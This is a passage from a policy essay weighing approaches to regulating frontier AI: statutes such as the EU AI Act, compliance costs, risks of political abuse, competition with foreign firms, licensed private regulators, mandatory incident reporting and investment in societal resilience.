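Laws are slow to pass and enforce. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By contrast, OpenAI overhauled its monitoring within weeks of disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. The slowness of laws is a strong reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but a weaker reason not to require companies to report incidents, since that duty need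 not change with each new model.

Compliance is also a heavier burden for small firms. Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year. That is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest pace, 1% for a company just above California's $500 million threshold and 25% for a start-up with $20 million. California and New York mostly exempt the start-up, which removes much of the problem, but a licensing requirement could bring it back. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that licensing tends to protect established companies from competition, and prefers standards based on practitioners' experience.

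Learning from experience works well for fraud, where each mistake hurts a limited number of people. It works badly for an attack that stops a country's payments, because the first such attack may cause greater losses than any company could repay.

The fear of political abuse is better supported than it was a year ago. The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, warns that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue can demand concessions, including over a model's output. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order had less to do with danger than with the government's quarrel with Anthropic. Nobody has proved this motive, but officials with unlimited discretion don't have to explain their decisions. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a quick appeal to a judge would reduce the risk of abuse while keeping the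 government's power to stop a model.

Limits on release could also help foreign rivals. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, argues that the June restrictions threatened to slow American companies and shift sales to Chinese ones. This argument is strong against export limits, which bind only American developers. It is weaker against rules like the EU's, which apply to everyone who sells there, and weaker still against a duty to publish a framework, which doesn't delay releases. None of these laws does much to stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

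### Designs that combine public and private power

In a 2023 paper, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed. This system could keep up with the technology better than a statute, and it would make the private rules compulsory.

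Credit rating agencies also competed for business from the companies they rated, and their ratings became too generous. The design therefore depends on how the government pays and punishes the private regulators. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this in *Both eyes open* (2023) and found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. A very good regulator deters unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody, earns nothing and has no reason to stay good. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government discovers that one missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. But this requires officials skilled enough to find what a private regulator missed, so the government must still employ experts.

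A smaller step would be to let companies keep their own frameworks but require them to disclose failures. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, with a power to investigate serious cases. Aviation has long had such a system. Mandatory reporting would place little burden on developers and would give legislators the evidence they now lack about whether stronger rules are necessary.

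In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) look beyond developers to the rest of society, whose resilience they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. For threats to economies and governments, resilience includes clean backups at banks, a second payment provider, deposit insurance that people trust, and paper ballots. These protect against any attacker, including one using a model from a company that no law reaches.

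Suppose criminals use regulated models for half of their attacks on banks, and a law halves those attacks. The total falls by a quarter, because attacks using other models continue as before. If banks instead halve the share of attacks that stop a service, outages fall by half, whichever models the attackers use. Doing both cuts outages by five-eighths. The numbers are invented, but resilience will have this advantage as long as capable open models are easy to get.

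Resilience has weaknesses too. Backups don't stop a chief executive from secretly misusing his company's best model. Resilience also makes potential victims pay for a danger that developers help to create, and a small hospital or local bank may not be able to afford it. A levy on frontier developers could cover part of the cost. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from that company alone.
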